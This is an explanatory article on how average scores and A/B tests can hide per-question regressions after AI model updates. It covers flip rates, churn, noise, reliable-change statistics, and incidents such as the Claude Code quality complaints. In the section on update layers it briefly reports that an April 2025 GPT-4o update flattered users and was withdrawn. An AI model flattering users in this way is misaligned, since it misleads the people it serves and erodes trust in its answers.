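# How Aggregate Metrics Hide Individual-Level Regressions After Model Updates

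## What a model update changes, how vendors check it, and what users report

Companies that offer AI models as a service change them often, and after many of these changes some users complain that the product has got worse. The company usually replies that its tests show no decline. Both can be right, because users are complaining about particular answers while the company is citing an aggregate metric, a single figure that summarises many test questions, conversations or users, such as average accuracy or the share of thumbs-up ratings. That figure can hold steady or rise even when there is a regression, meaning that the new version does worse at something the old version did well. It can also hold steady because nothing got worse and the users are mistaken.

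In a typical dispute in the spring of 2026, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained for several weeks that it had got worse. Most of them used Claude Code, a tool in which the model reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's own machine. According to *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), a widely shared analysis, apparently by a senior director at the chip company AMD, described a change between late February and early March. Claude had earlier read several files before changing anything, but it now edited sooner, made more mistakes and needed more correction. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the analyst had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning but had not reduced it. He also confirmed that the company had lowered the default "effort" setting in March, after users complained that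 the model used too many tokens (the chunks of text by which vendors meter use). *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) added the theory that people had got used to something that once felt magical and had started to notice its flaws, in which case Claude need not have declined at all. Later in April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model.

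### The layers of an update

A model update is any change to the system that users get, and "the model" in everyday speech covers several layers of that system.

The weights, at the bottom, are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. A vendor changes them by training the model further. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, this way in April 2025 and began withdrawing the new version within days because it flattered users.

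The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the vendor places before every conversation. Changing a few sentences in it can change a model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's model Grok on the platform X. The company blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

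Default settings matter because most people never change them. Programmers could raise Claude Code's effort level again from a menu, for example, but Nolan noted that subscribers using Claude's desktop version had no such option at the time.

The software around the model can also change. In a coding tool, programmers call this software the harness. It assembles the prompt, supplies tools such as a file editor, and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model sees. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness separately by running one fixed model inside 35 successive releases of a harness called Qwen Code, giving each release the same 50 bug-fixing tasks twice. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend over time. One release used 52% more tokens per task than its predecessor, published a day earlier,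 but solved the same share, 26%. The project's automated checks had passed every change behind the declines the paper documented.

The last component is the serving hardware, meaning the machines that run the model, and the low-level code that spreads requests among them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), which describes a week-long investigation into OpenAI's coding tool Codex, reports slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which the team then removed. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently degraded Claude's answers, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

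A change to any of these layers can look the same from the outside. If Claude starts giving a programmer less detailed answers, the cause could be a lower effort setting, a new instruction to be brief, a harness that drops part of the conversation, or new weights. Version labels are of limited help. In ordinary software, a developer adopts a numbered version of a component and decides when to move to the next. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how language model providers instead change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged endpoint, the address to which a customer's program sends its requests.

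Even specialists have trouble identifying what changed in a model. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers, over more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Their method detects changes but cannot distinguish new weights from new machines. When they asked four providers about particular changes, two declined to give details and two did not answer. Ordinary users have much less information. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that programmers who report a decline after a harness update consistently blame the model.

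### What vendors measure

Vendors use much the same kinds of evidence to decide whether an update is safe to release and to answer complaints. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode, describes the evidence OpenAI uses.

An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts, before or apart from real use. The vendor runs the new version on, say, a thousand mathematics or coding problems and reports the share it gets right. That figure is an average over prompts, and each prompt usually counts equally, regardless of how many people depend on that kind of task. Tasks missing from the set don't affect the score.

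Expert spot checks are less structured. A few staff who know the product well spend hours talking to the new version and form an overall impression of whether it behaves as it should, based on whatever they think to try. They can catch an oddity that nobody has written a test for, but they are unlikely to reproduce the conditions of a user's project in its third week.

In an A/B test, the vendor randomly gives users either the old or the new version and compares their average outcomes, such as thumbs-up ratings or preferences between two answers. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the update, so any difference larger than chance would produce must come from the update. But the test compares averages over users or conversations, and an average gain of one point could mean that everyone gained a little or that many people gained while a few lost a lot. When the outcome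 is a rating, the average also covers only the people who rate.

Finally, usage statistics measure how many people come back after a release, how often, and for how long. They average over all customers, including new ones, and change with prices, holidays and competitors as well as with quality. People may also keep using a product that has become worse because switching is inconvenient.

The Codex investigation shows what a vendor can miss by checking only these figures. According to Tibo, the team saw no immediate evidence of trouble in its headline product metrics or its own use of the tool. It then related hourly user retention to hardware, software version, operating system and other features of each request. Older machines stood out slightly, which matched separate tests on each type of hardware. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer,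 affecting less than 0.25% of sessions. Even if all those sessions had failed, the overall success rate would have dropped by less than a quarter of a percentage point. The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline, so the metrics were roughly accurate for Codex as a whole, but users whose answers switched to Korean were also right that something was wrong.

### Noise, and four statistical terms

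An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Vendors build in some of this variation by having the model pick each token partly at random from a list of likely ones. Some variation remains even with the random choice turned off. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces it mainly to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. A different order gives slightly different sums, which can change which token the model picks. So a user who gets a worse answer to the same prompt on Friday than on Monday has learned very little about whether the model changed.

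Sampling noise is the variation a figure shows because it rests on a limited number of prompts, runs or users. It affects averages too, though less. In an invented A/B test, users rate 500 conversations with each version and approve of 400 with the old version (80%) and 390 with the new one (78%). That difference could be sampling noise, so it doesn't establish that the new version is worse.

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible true values, based on the data. Analysts usually compute it at 95%, which means that if they repeated the procedure many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the interval for the change runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, so the data are consistent with either a serious decline or a modest improvement.

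A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good. One can estimate it by shuffling the data, as Chauvin and colleagues do in their own test. Here, the method pools all 1,000 ratings, splits them at random into two groups of 500, records the difference between the groups, and repeats this thousands of times. The groups differ by two points or more, in either direction, in about 48% of the splits, so the p-value is 0.48. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A value of 0.48 does not mean that the versions are equal, or that there is a 48% chance that they are.

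Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. If approval truly fell from 80% to 78%, a test with 500 rated conversations per version would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time. The vendor would need about 6,500 per version to reach the usual target of 80% power. Without knowing the power, a reader cannot tell whether "we found no significant decline" is strong evidence against a decline or almost none.

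In the harness experiment, scores ranged from 23% to 39% across 35 releases. Each release's score rests on 50 tasks run twice, and the two runs disagreed on about 12% of the tasks. With that much scatter, 35 releases of identical quality would still show a gap of roughly 10 points between the highest and lowest scores. The observed gap was 16 points, so some of it is probably real, but a good part may be noise. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to actual changes, partly because a comparison of the two runs gave a p-value of 0.478. That comparison tests whether one run scored consistently higher than the other, so it does not show that the scatter is small.

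### Two possible mistakes

A vendor faced with complaints can dismiss a regression that is real, or chase one that does not exist.

When a vendor dismisses complaints about an update, users are harmed first. Those who have built software on the model may be harmed most. *Test Before You Deploy* lists lower accuracy, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output that the customer's program can no longer read. These users may also spend days looking for the fault in their own code because nobody told them the model had changed. The vendor's losses, in trust and cancelled subscriptions, tend to come later.

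Investigating a regression that doesn't exist takes up the vendor's engineering time. To investigate Codex, OpenAI assigned a squad to work on nothing else for a week, triaged more than 100 reports a day and removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn pieces of code on or off). That search did find faults, but a search that finds none takes about as much work. Withdrawing an update can also make the product worse for users it suited. Cherny acknowledged such a downside when he proposed to put some business customers of Claude Code back on high effort, which would give them more reasoning but also slower answers and higher token use.

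With a given amount of evidence, reducing false alarms means missing more real changes, and vice versa. Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual level, a very strict threshold that keeps false alarms rare but misses small changes. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once. In practice the vendor chooses the threshold, but its customers suffer most of the immediate harm when the threshold is too high.

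### Three claims inside one complaint

In November 2026 the website Android Authority published a poll asking readers whether Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Walker (2026) reports in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* that over 60% of the more than 1,200 votes were for yes. Readers chose whether to take part, and people with a grievance are more likely to vote, so the percentage is little evidence of what Gemini's users in general think. The question also combines three claims: that the system changed, that it now does worse on some task, and that somebody was harmed as a result.

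Each of these can be true without the next. The Codex team found that its software had begun adding two extra line breaks around the description of the model's tools, but concluded that this had no effect on performance. A model can get worse at a task that hardly anyone gives it. Users can also be harmed with no loss of ability. The Qwen Code release that used 52% more tokens solved as many tasks as before, but anyone paying by the token would have paid more. And a person's results can get worse while the vendor changes nothing, for instance because the person has connected more and more outside tools to the model. Tibo reports that Codex users were doing this and recommends simpler setups.

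The claims also call for different evidence. The vendor's own records can establish whether the system changed, provided that someone checks every layer. Determining whether it got worse at a task requires repeated trials of that task on both versions. Harm depends on what people were using the system for and how the failure affected them, and the vendor may know very little about either.

Vendors' replies often address only part of this. The Decoder reported that when users complained about an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's Alex Albert said that an investigation had found no widespread issues and that the company had not changed the model or the pipeline that serves it. If accurate, his reply rules out new weights and new serving code, but not changes to the system prompt or the website's software. It also leaves open the possibility of problems that are serious for some people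 but not widespread.

Much of the anger in 2026 was about whether Anthropic had weakened Claude on purpose to save computing power, which the company denied. A vendor's motive matters for how far customers should trust it, but not for whether the product got worse, because lowering a default has the same effect on answers whether the vendor did it to please users or to save money.

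## How an average score can rise while many answers get worse

Suppose a vendor gives the same test to the old and the new version of a model and marks every answer right or wrong. Each test item then belongs to one of four groups: both versions get it right, neither does, only the old version does (a negative flip), or only the new version does (a positive flip). The old version's accuracy is the share of items that both get right plus the share of negative flips. The new version's accuracy is the share that both get right plus the share of positive flips. Subtracting the old figure from the new one cancels the items that both get right, which leaves

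change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

where both rates are shares of all test items. Churn, the share of items whose result changes in either direction, is the sum of the same two rates:

churn = positive flip rate + negative flip rate

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) gives both formulas for prompt revisions, but the formulas hold for any change to a system. A change in accuracy is therefore gains minus losses, so very different amounts of each can produce the same change.

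### Gains, losses and what they are divided by

If accuracy on a 1,000-question test rises from 70% to 72%, both versions might answer 630 questions correctly, the old version alone another 70, and the new version alone another 90. The positive flip rate would be 9% and the negative flip rate 7%, and the difference is the 2-point gain that the vendor reports. The new version would still get 70 of the 700 questions that the old version answered correctly wrong, or 10%.

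The same 2-point rise could also come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 300 gains and 280 losses. There can't be more than 280 losses, because each loss is an error by the new version, which makes only 280 errors.

The reported loss also depends on the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate for image classifiers as a share of all test items, which gives 7% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses the same name for the share of previously correct items, which gives 10%. Dividing the first figure by the old accuracy gives the second. The gap between them grows as the old accuracy falls, so comparing papers without checking the denominator can be badly misleading.

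Real updates are often as bad as the worked example or worse. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within four families of openly available models with seven to nine billion parameters. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose by 2.1 points, but Qwen 3 missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen 2.5 had answered correctly (29.3% of them, or about 12% of all 3,000 questions). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same update lost only 31 of 1,196 correct answers, or 2.6%. Both versions solved more than 90% of those problems, and a new version that makes few errors can have only a few negative flips.

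Churn can also be large when accuracy hardly moves. Mitra and Mahmud had GPT-5 rewrite the prompts of two smaller models. On 49 test questions about the law of hearsay, one of the smaller models gained 8 correct answers and lost 9, and the other gained 7 and lost 6. Each model's score changed by only one question, though results changed on about a third of the questions for the first model and about a quarter for the second. A company that saw such a small change in score after rewriting its system prompt might reasonably conclude that the rewrite had little effect.

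*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) tested how five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models labeled comments as toxic or not, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy improved, at least one previously correct label became wrong. This older, often quoted figure deserves less weight because each test had 174 or 1,000 comments, and a single lost label was enough to count. Two other findings are more informative. Individual predictions went from right to wrong 10.9% of the time, and on discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90% of these losses were on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5% of the set. That update would have affected an operator using the model to catch abuse much more than the average suggests.

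### How many losses to expect

To judge whether a negative flip rate of 7% is high, it helps to know what it would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated. The old version gets 70% of questions right and the new version gets 28% wrong. If the new errors fell on questions without regard to how the old version had done, the negative flip rate would be

0.70 × 0.28 = 0.196, or 19.6%.

The same reasoning gives 0.30 × 0.72 = 21.6% for positive flips. So two versions with unrelated errors would switch between right and wrong on about 41% of the questions, while the average again rose by only 2 points. The observed negative flip rate of 7% is a little over a third of the 19.6% benchmark. Yan and colleagues call this ratio the relative negative flip rate and use it to compare updates at different levels of accuracy.

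Actual rates usually fall below the benchmark because some questions are hard for every version and others are easy for every version, but they are rarely close to zero. Yan and colleagues describe two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in the random numbers that training started from. Both scored 78.3%, and they differed on 10.4% of the images. If gains and losses were equal, as the identical scores imply, replacing one with the other would produce 5.2% negative flips and no improvement in the score. Retraining a model is therefore likely to cause some losses unless the developer uses a training method designed to prevent them.

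Wang's (2025) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* allows a similar estimate for language models. It compares the scores of more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. When each model answers each question once, the variance across questions of the difference between their scores equals churn minus the square of the net change. Wang found that on most tests this variance is close to A(1 − A), where A is one model's accuracy. For two models that both score around 70%, that implies churn of about 21%, half of what we would expect if their errors were unrelated. Wang's pairs include models from different companies, so an update within one family may well produce less churn.

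Higher churn also makes the measured change in the average less certain. In the worked example, churn is 16% and the vendor measured a 2-point gain on 1,000 questions. The standard error of that gain (its typical sampling error) is √((0.16 − 0.02²)/1,000), or about 1.3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of half a point to a rise of 4.5 points, so the result is compatible with no gain.

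### Why one answer per question misleads

All of these counts use one answer per question from each version, but a language model's answer to the same question can vary between runs. It is better to consider each version's pass probability on each question, which is the chance that it answers correctly. If the pass probability is p and the update changes nothing, comparing one old answer with one new answer still shows a negative flip with probability p(1 − p), and a positive flip just as often. At p = 0.5, each happens a quarter of the time.

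Suppose the old version always gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, and gets the remaining 20% right half the time. Its average accuracy is 70%. Running the test twice on this unchanged version would give about 5% negative flips and 5% positive flips. So most of the 7% in the worked example could be noise, and nobody could tell from one answer per question.

Comparing a single answer from each version can also miss real losses. If the probability of passing a question falls from 90% to 50%, the comparison shows a negative flip only 45% of the time. It shows no change 50% of the time and an improvement the other 5%.

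Many researchers try to avoid the problem by using greedy decoding, a setting that makes the model always choose its most likely next token. This removes most of the variation, but it shows only which answer is most likely. If the pass probability on a yes-or-no question falls from 95% to 55%, the greedy answer is still correct, even though a user at ordinary settings now gets a wrong answer 45% of the time instead of 5%. A fall from 51% to 49% counts as a negative flip, though no user would notice it.

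Sheng and Lu used greedy decoding, and their data suggest that many of the answers lost on MMLU-Pro were already unstable before the update. In each of the five updates, the old version was less confident in a randomly chosen lost answer than in a randomly chosen kept one between 74% and 84% of the time. This pattern was weaker on mathematics and programming tasks. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 63.8% of the lost labels were on comments where a model gave the same label in all 20 repeated runs. Unstable answers therefore explain some of the flips in that experiment, but probably not most.

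The remedy is to ask each version the same question many times and compare the shares of correct answers, or pass rates. If a version answers a question correctly with probability p, the standard error of its pass rate over K answers is √(p(1 − p)/K). When p is 0.5, the standard error is 50 percentage points with one answer, 16 with ten and 7 with fifty. The flip identity still holds in a slightly different form, with the change in the average score equal to the average change in pass rate across all questions.

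Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from testing on one set of questions and not on others of the same kind. More answers per question reduce prediction noise, but only more questions reduce data noise. Data noise matters to a vendor making a claim about coding in general, but not to a customer who only wants to know whether 20 particular prompts got worse. Wang finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise when both models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2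 and 4.

### The Reliable Change Index

Once every question has a pass rate for each version, the analyst still has to decide which differences are too large to be noise. Clinical psychologists face the same problem with patients who fill in a questionnaire before and after therapy. In 1991 Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax proposed the Reliable Change Index for it. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, give the formula as

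RCI = (score after − score before) / standard error of the difference.

If the patient has not changed, the index should follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it would fall above 1.96 or below −1.96 by chance only 5% of the time. When higher scores are better, an index above 1.96 counts as reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as reliable deterioration.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) replaces patients with test questions and the two sessions with two versions of a model.

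1. Ask each version every question ten times and record the share of correct answers.
2. Split the ten answers at random into two sets of five, and correlate the pass rates in one set with those in the other across all questions. Repeat this 1,000 times, correct for the small size of the sets, and take the median. The result is the reliability r, which would be 1 if there were no noise.
3. Compute each version's standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − r), where SD is the standard deviation of the pass rates across questions.
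4. Combine the two versions' errors: S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
5. For each question, divide the change in pass rate by S and compare the result with 1.96.

For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, two small models from Meta, the errors were 0.058 and 0.062. S was therefore 0.085, and a change in pass rate had to exceed 0.167 to count. Each question had ten answers, so its pass rate could only move in steps of 0.1. A question therefore counted as changed if the new version got at least two more or at least two fewer answers right than the old one.

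Cacioli applied this to 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Churn, the share of questions that reliably improved or deteriorated, was 21% for Llama and 28% for Qwen. Improvements only slightly outnumbered deteriorations. For Qwen, 15.3% of all questions improved and 12.7% deteriorated.

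The two model families got worse in different subjects. Llama 3.1 improved on balance in law, economics and psychology but got worse in physics, where about three questions deteriorated for every two that improved. Qwen 3 improved in physics, economics and psychology but got worse in law, where five deteriorated for every four that improved. A law firm and an engineering firm that upgraded to the same model because its average score rose could have seen opposite results. The two families' changes on individual questions were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11, which counts against the idea that certain questions are unstable for every model.

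The index may flag too many questions. Chalmers and Campbell describe a known weakness in it. It uses one standard error for everybody, although measurement is noisier in the middle of the scale than at the ends, so it flags false changes in the middle and misses real ones at the extremes. This effect is severe with ten answers. If both versions have a pass probability of exactly 50% on a question, their scores will differ by two or more about half the time. Cacioli reports that using separate standard errors for easy and hard questions flags even more changes, but this does not solve the problem for questions in the middle.

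Most of the churn is probably not due to chance, because so many of the changes were large. About 15% of all questions for Llama and 24% for Qwen moved by at least four answers in ten. Chance alone would produce a change that large only about 12% of the time, even on the noisiest questions. Half of Qwen's changed questions moved by at least nine answers in ten.

Cacioli also compared the counts with a permutation null, meaning the results of the same analysis after the labels "old" and "new" are shuffled at random. For Qwen, 306 questions improved, just above the 299 that shuffling exceeded only 5% of the time. Another 254 deteriorated, which was within the range that shuffling produced. But Cacioli shuffled whole blocks of ten answers. Swapping a question's two blocks reverses the direction of its change but not its size, so all 560 changed questions remain in the null and are split at random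 between gains and losses, with about 280 each way, give or take a couple of dozen. The test therefore shows that Qwen's losses were no more numerous than an even split would give, but it can't show that they were noise. The size of the changes suggests that most were not.

The Llama counts are less usable because they are inconsistent. A churn of 21.3% corresponds to 426 questions, but the paper lists 321 improved and 270 deteriorated, a total of 591. Its null threshold of 229 fits the smaller total, so the statement that both counts exceed the threshold means little.

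Finally, Cacioli checked whether greedy single answers would have detected the same changes in the Llama pair. They showed no change on 179 (42%) of the 425 questions that the index flagged. They flipped on 329 questions, but 83 (25%) of those had no reliable change. The index may have flagged some of the 179 by mistake, so the single answers' true miss rate is probably somewhat lower than 42%.

### A stricter test on larger models

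Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, avoided most of these problems by collecting more answers and testing each question separately. They asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. They then compared the models in pairs, as a customer who had to switch from one to the next would.

For each question, they began with Fisher's exact test. If the old version gets 45 of its 50 answers right and the new version gets 33 of its 50, the test gives a p-value of 0.007. This is the exact value that repeatedly shuffling the 100 answers between the two versions would estimate. Unlike the Reliable Change Index, the test requires a larger difference for questions with pass rates in the middle and a smaller one for those with pass rates near 0% or 100%.

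With 500 questions, a single p-value below 0.05 means little, since up to 25 unchanged questions could fall below that threshold by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. The procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of questions. That question and all those ranked before it count as significant. In a set of 500, a fall from 45 right answers to 33, which has a p-value of 0.007, passes only if at least 71 questions pass in total. In Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on knowledge questions, 68 passed, so such a fall would have narrowly missed.

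They also required the pass rate to change by at least 20 percentage points, so that a tiny but well-measured shift would not count. They labeled questions that met both conditions "reliably improved" or "reliably regressed". If the 95% confidence interval lay entirely within 20 points of zero, they called the versions practically equivalent, and they called everything else inconclusive.

Finally, Xu and Wu used a permutation null to estimate how many questions would appear to change through sampling noise alone. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers, split them at random into two sets of 50, and reran the whole procedure, repeating this 1,000 times. Unlike Cacioli's block shuffling, this method shuffles individual answers, so it breaks up any real difference between the versions. In all nine comparisons, the 95th percentile for the share of changed questions was 0.0%, so sampling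 noise explains almost none of the changes in the table below. However, Xu and Wu queried the models one after another over two weeks, so the results could include the effects of any change in OpenAI's servers during that time.

The tests used 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad mathematics problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and 300 instruction-following prompts from IFBench.

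| Move | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably regressed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
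| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every comparison contains both gains and losses. Mathematics had the largest rise in average score, 7.3 points, but also had reliable regressions on 6 problems out of 100. On the direct move from GPT-5.4 to Sol, instruction following dropped by 2 points, although results improved on more than a tenth of the prompts. Most questions in each row, between 54% and 80%, were practically equivalent across the two models. The nine rows are not independent, because the three moves reuse the same three sets of answers.

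Xu and Wu also drew one answer at random from each set of 50 to see what a single run would have shown. Across the nine comparisons, 202 question-level results were reliable regressions. With single answers, 87 of these appeared as negative flips, 105 as no change, and 10 as improvements. There were 175 negative flips in all, so only about half were reliable regressions. Of the rest, 54 were on questions with inconclusive results, 26 on questions where the versions were practically equivalent, and 8 on questions that had improved.

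The shares in the table are not estimates of how much of an ordinary customer's work an update breaks, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with headroom, meaning tests on which the models neither always succeed nor always fail. They tried eleven candidates and required that at least 35% of the sampled questions have some model scoring between 10% and 90%. Then they took the best candidate in each category. MMLU-Pro, on which Cacioli's much smaller models churned heavily, was rejected because only 7% of its sampled questions met that condition. These large models would have shown far fewer changes on a test like that. The study does not measure headroom in real use, which depends on what people ask.

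### When the scoring or the prompt decides the result

Whether an answer has become worse can depend on how it is scored. IFBench tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and it scores responses in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks it again after cleaning up a fixed set of surface features, so small formatting faults don't count. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points, while the loose score fell by 0.04. Out of 15,000 responses, the number that were simply wrong went from 4,528 to 4,534, while format failures rose from 771 to 1,352.

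After the same update, a person reading Sol's answers would have had little to complain about, but a company whose software reads them automatically would have had failures where it previously had none.

The customer's prompt can matter just as much. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, using human grades as the standard. It tested two established prompts. UMBRELA asks the model for a grade directly. EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions about the query, then derives the grade from those ratings. When Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced 2.5 Flash, agreement with the human grades rose under both prompts, but the negative flip rate was 4.8% with UMBRELA and 11.5% with EXAM.

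Neither prompt is safer in general. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, the order reversed, with 28.0% negative flips under UMBRELA and 11.5% under EXAM, even though average agreement under EXAM rose. The 28.0% must be a share of all judgements, although Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of those the older model got right. Under UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini agreed with the human grade at most 60% of the time, and 28% of that is about 17 points. But agreement fell by at least 20 points, and by the flip identity, losses can't be smaller than the net fall. The newer model therefore got nearly half of the judgements that the older one had got right wrong.

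Each of these rates is based on one answer per judgement at the greedy setting. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini runs three times on one of their two sets of queries, and the totals hardly changed. With thousands of judgements in a set, this suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the flips, though they did not measure it for individual judgements. They explain the difference between the prompts more tentatively, suggesting that EXAM's several steps give a small change in the model more places to alter the result, while its explicit questions can also keep results stable when the model has changed a great deal. In 18.3% of the EXAM regressions they examined in the Gemini family, the newer model reasoned soundly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. Another model made this diagnosis, and the researchers checked 50 cases by hand.

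Ma and colleagues had found the same dependence in 2023 with much simpler prompts. Between two releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on one set of comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a bare instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the prompt included two worked examples. OpenAI kept the same model name after the update. Even if a vendor had measured negative flips with its own prompts, a customer using a different prompt could have seen the opposite effect.

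## What an update costs people who have learned the old model, and training that limits the cost

A negative flip does the most harm when the user has stopped checking that kind of answer. People who work with a model for months get a sense of where it goes wrong. A programmer may accept its unit tests after a glance but always rewrite its database queries. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, call this sense the user's mental model, a set of beliefs about which inputs the AI will handle correctly.

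Microsoft Research's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who finds a diagnosis model most helpful for her older patients. An update raises its accuracy from 95% to 98% but, without her knowing, adds mistakes on older patients. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them older. The old version makes 50 mistakes, 2 on older patients and 48 on younger ones. She follows it for older patients and diagnoses everyone else herself, so if her own diagnoses are right, only 2 mistakes reach patients. The new version makes 20 mistakes, but 16 are on older patients. If she keeps working this way, all 16 reach patients, eight times as many as before, even though the model makes fewer than half as many mistakes overall.

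Until she understands the new version, she is worse off with it than with the old one, even though it is the better model. Once she understands it, she could follow it for younger patients and diagnose the 200 older ones herself. She would then let through 4 mistakes and save a great deal of work.

### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested whether this happens to real people. They built a web game in which workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk sorted 150 box-like objects into defective and not defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. Each turn had four steps:

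1. An object appeared. The worker could see its shape, colour and size, but not its contents.
2. Marvin recommended a label.
3. The worker either accepted the recommendation or chose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.
4. The game showed the payoff, which was a gain of 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

The true labels were random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could only learn which objects Marvin got wrong, for example all those that were both blue and square, and they had to learn this to earn anything. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation earned an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as always choosing "compute".

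At the 75th turn, halfway through the objects, three groups of workers got an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For the first group, the update left Marvin's weak spot where it was. The second group got a compatible update, which shrank the weak spot without adding new errors, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares, for instance. The third group got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on some objects it had previously got right. All three groups were compared with workers who got no update.

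Workers who received the incompatible update to Marvin did worse than workers who kept the less accurate old version, but compatible updates improved results. The incompatible update disrupted workers' performance while they learned where Marvin now failed, and then their performance stabilized again.

The payoffs explain why a five-point gain in accuracy was so easy to cancel. A worker who always knew when Marvin was wrong would earn 4 cents on every correct recommendation and nothing on the rest. The update would earn that worker an extra 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 cents per object, or 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong recommendation costs 16 cents, which is more than the whole gain. Bansal and colleagues deliberately set a large penalty for mistakes to imitate high-stakes decisions. With a smaller penalty or a longer game, the update would have been more likely to raise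 earnings. The experiment shows that a more accurate update can lower the joint performance of person and model, but not how often real updates do.

The game also differs from ordinary use of a chatbot or coding tool because workers learned after every object whether they had been right. A programmer may not discover a bad answer for weeks, so relearning could take much longer. On the other hand, Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, and people in the study learned such rules less easily when they involved more features or when the errors were partly random. No rule that simple describes a language model's errors, so its users probably have a vaguer mental model of when it fails and lose less when an update makes that mental model outdated.

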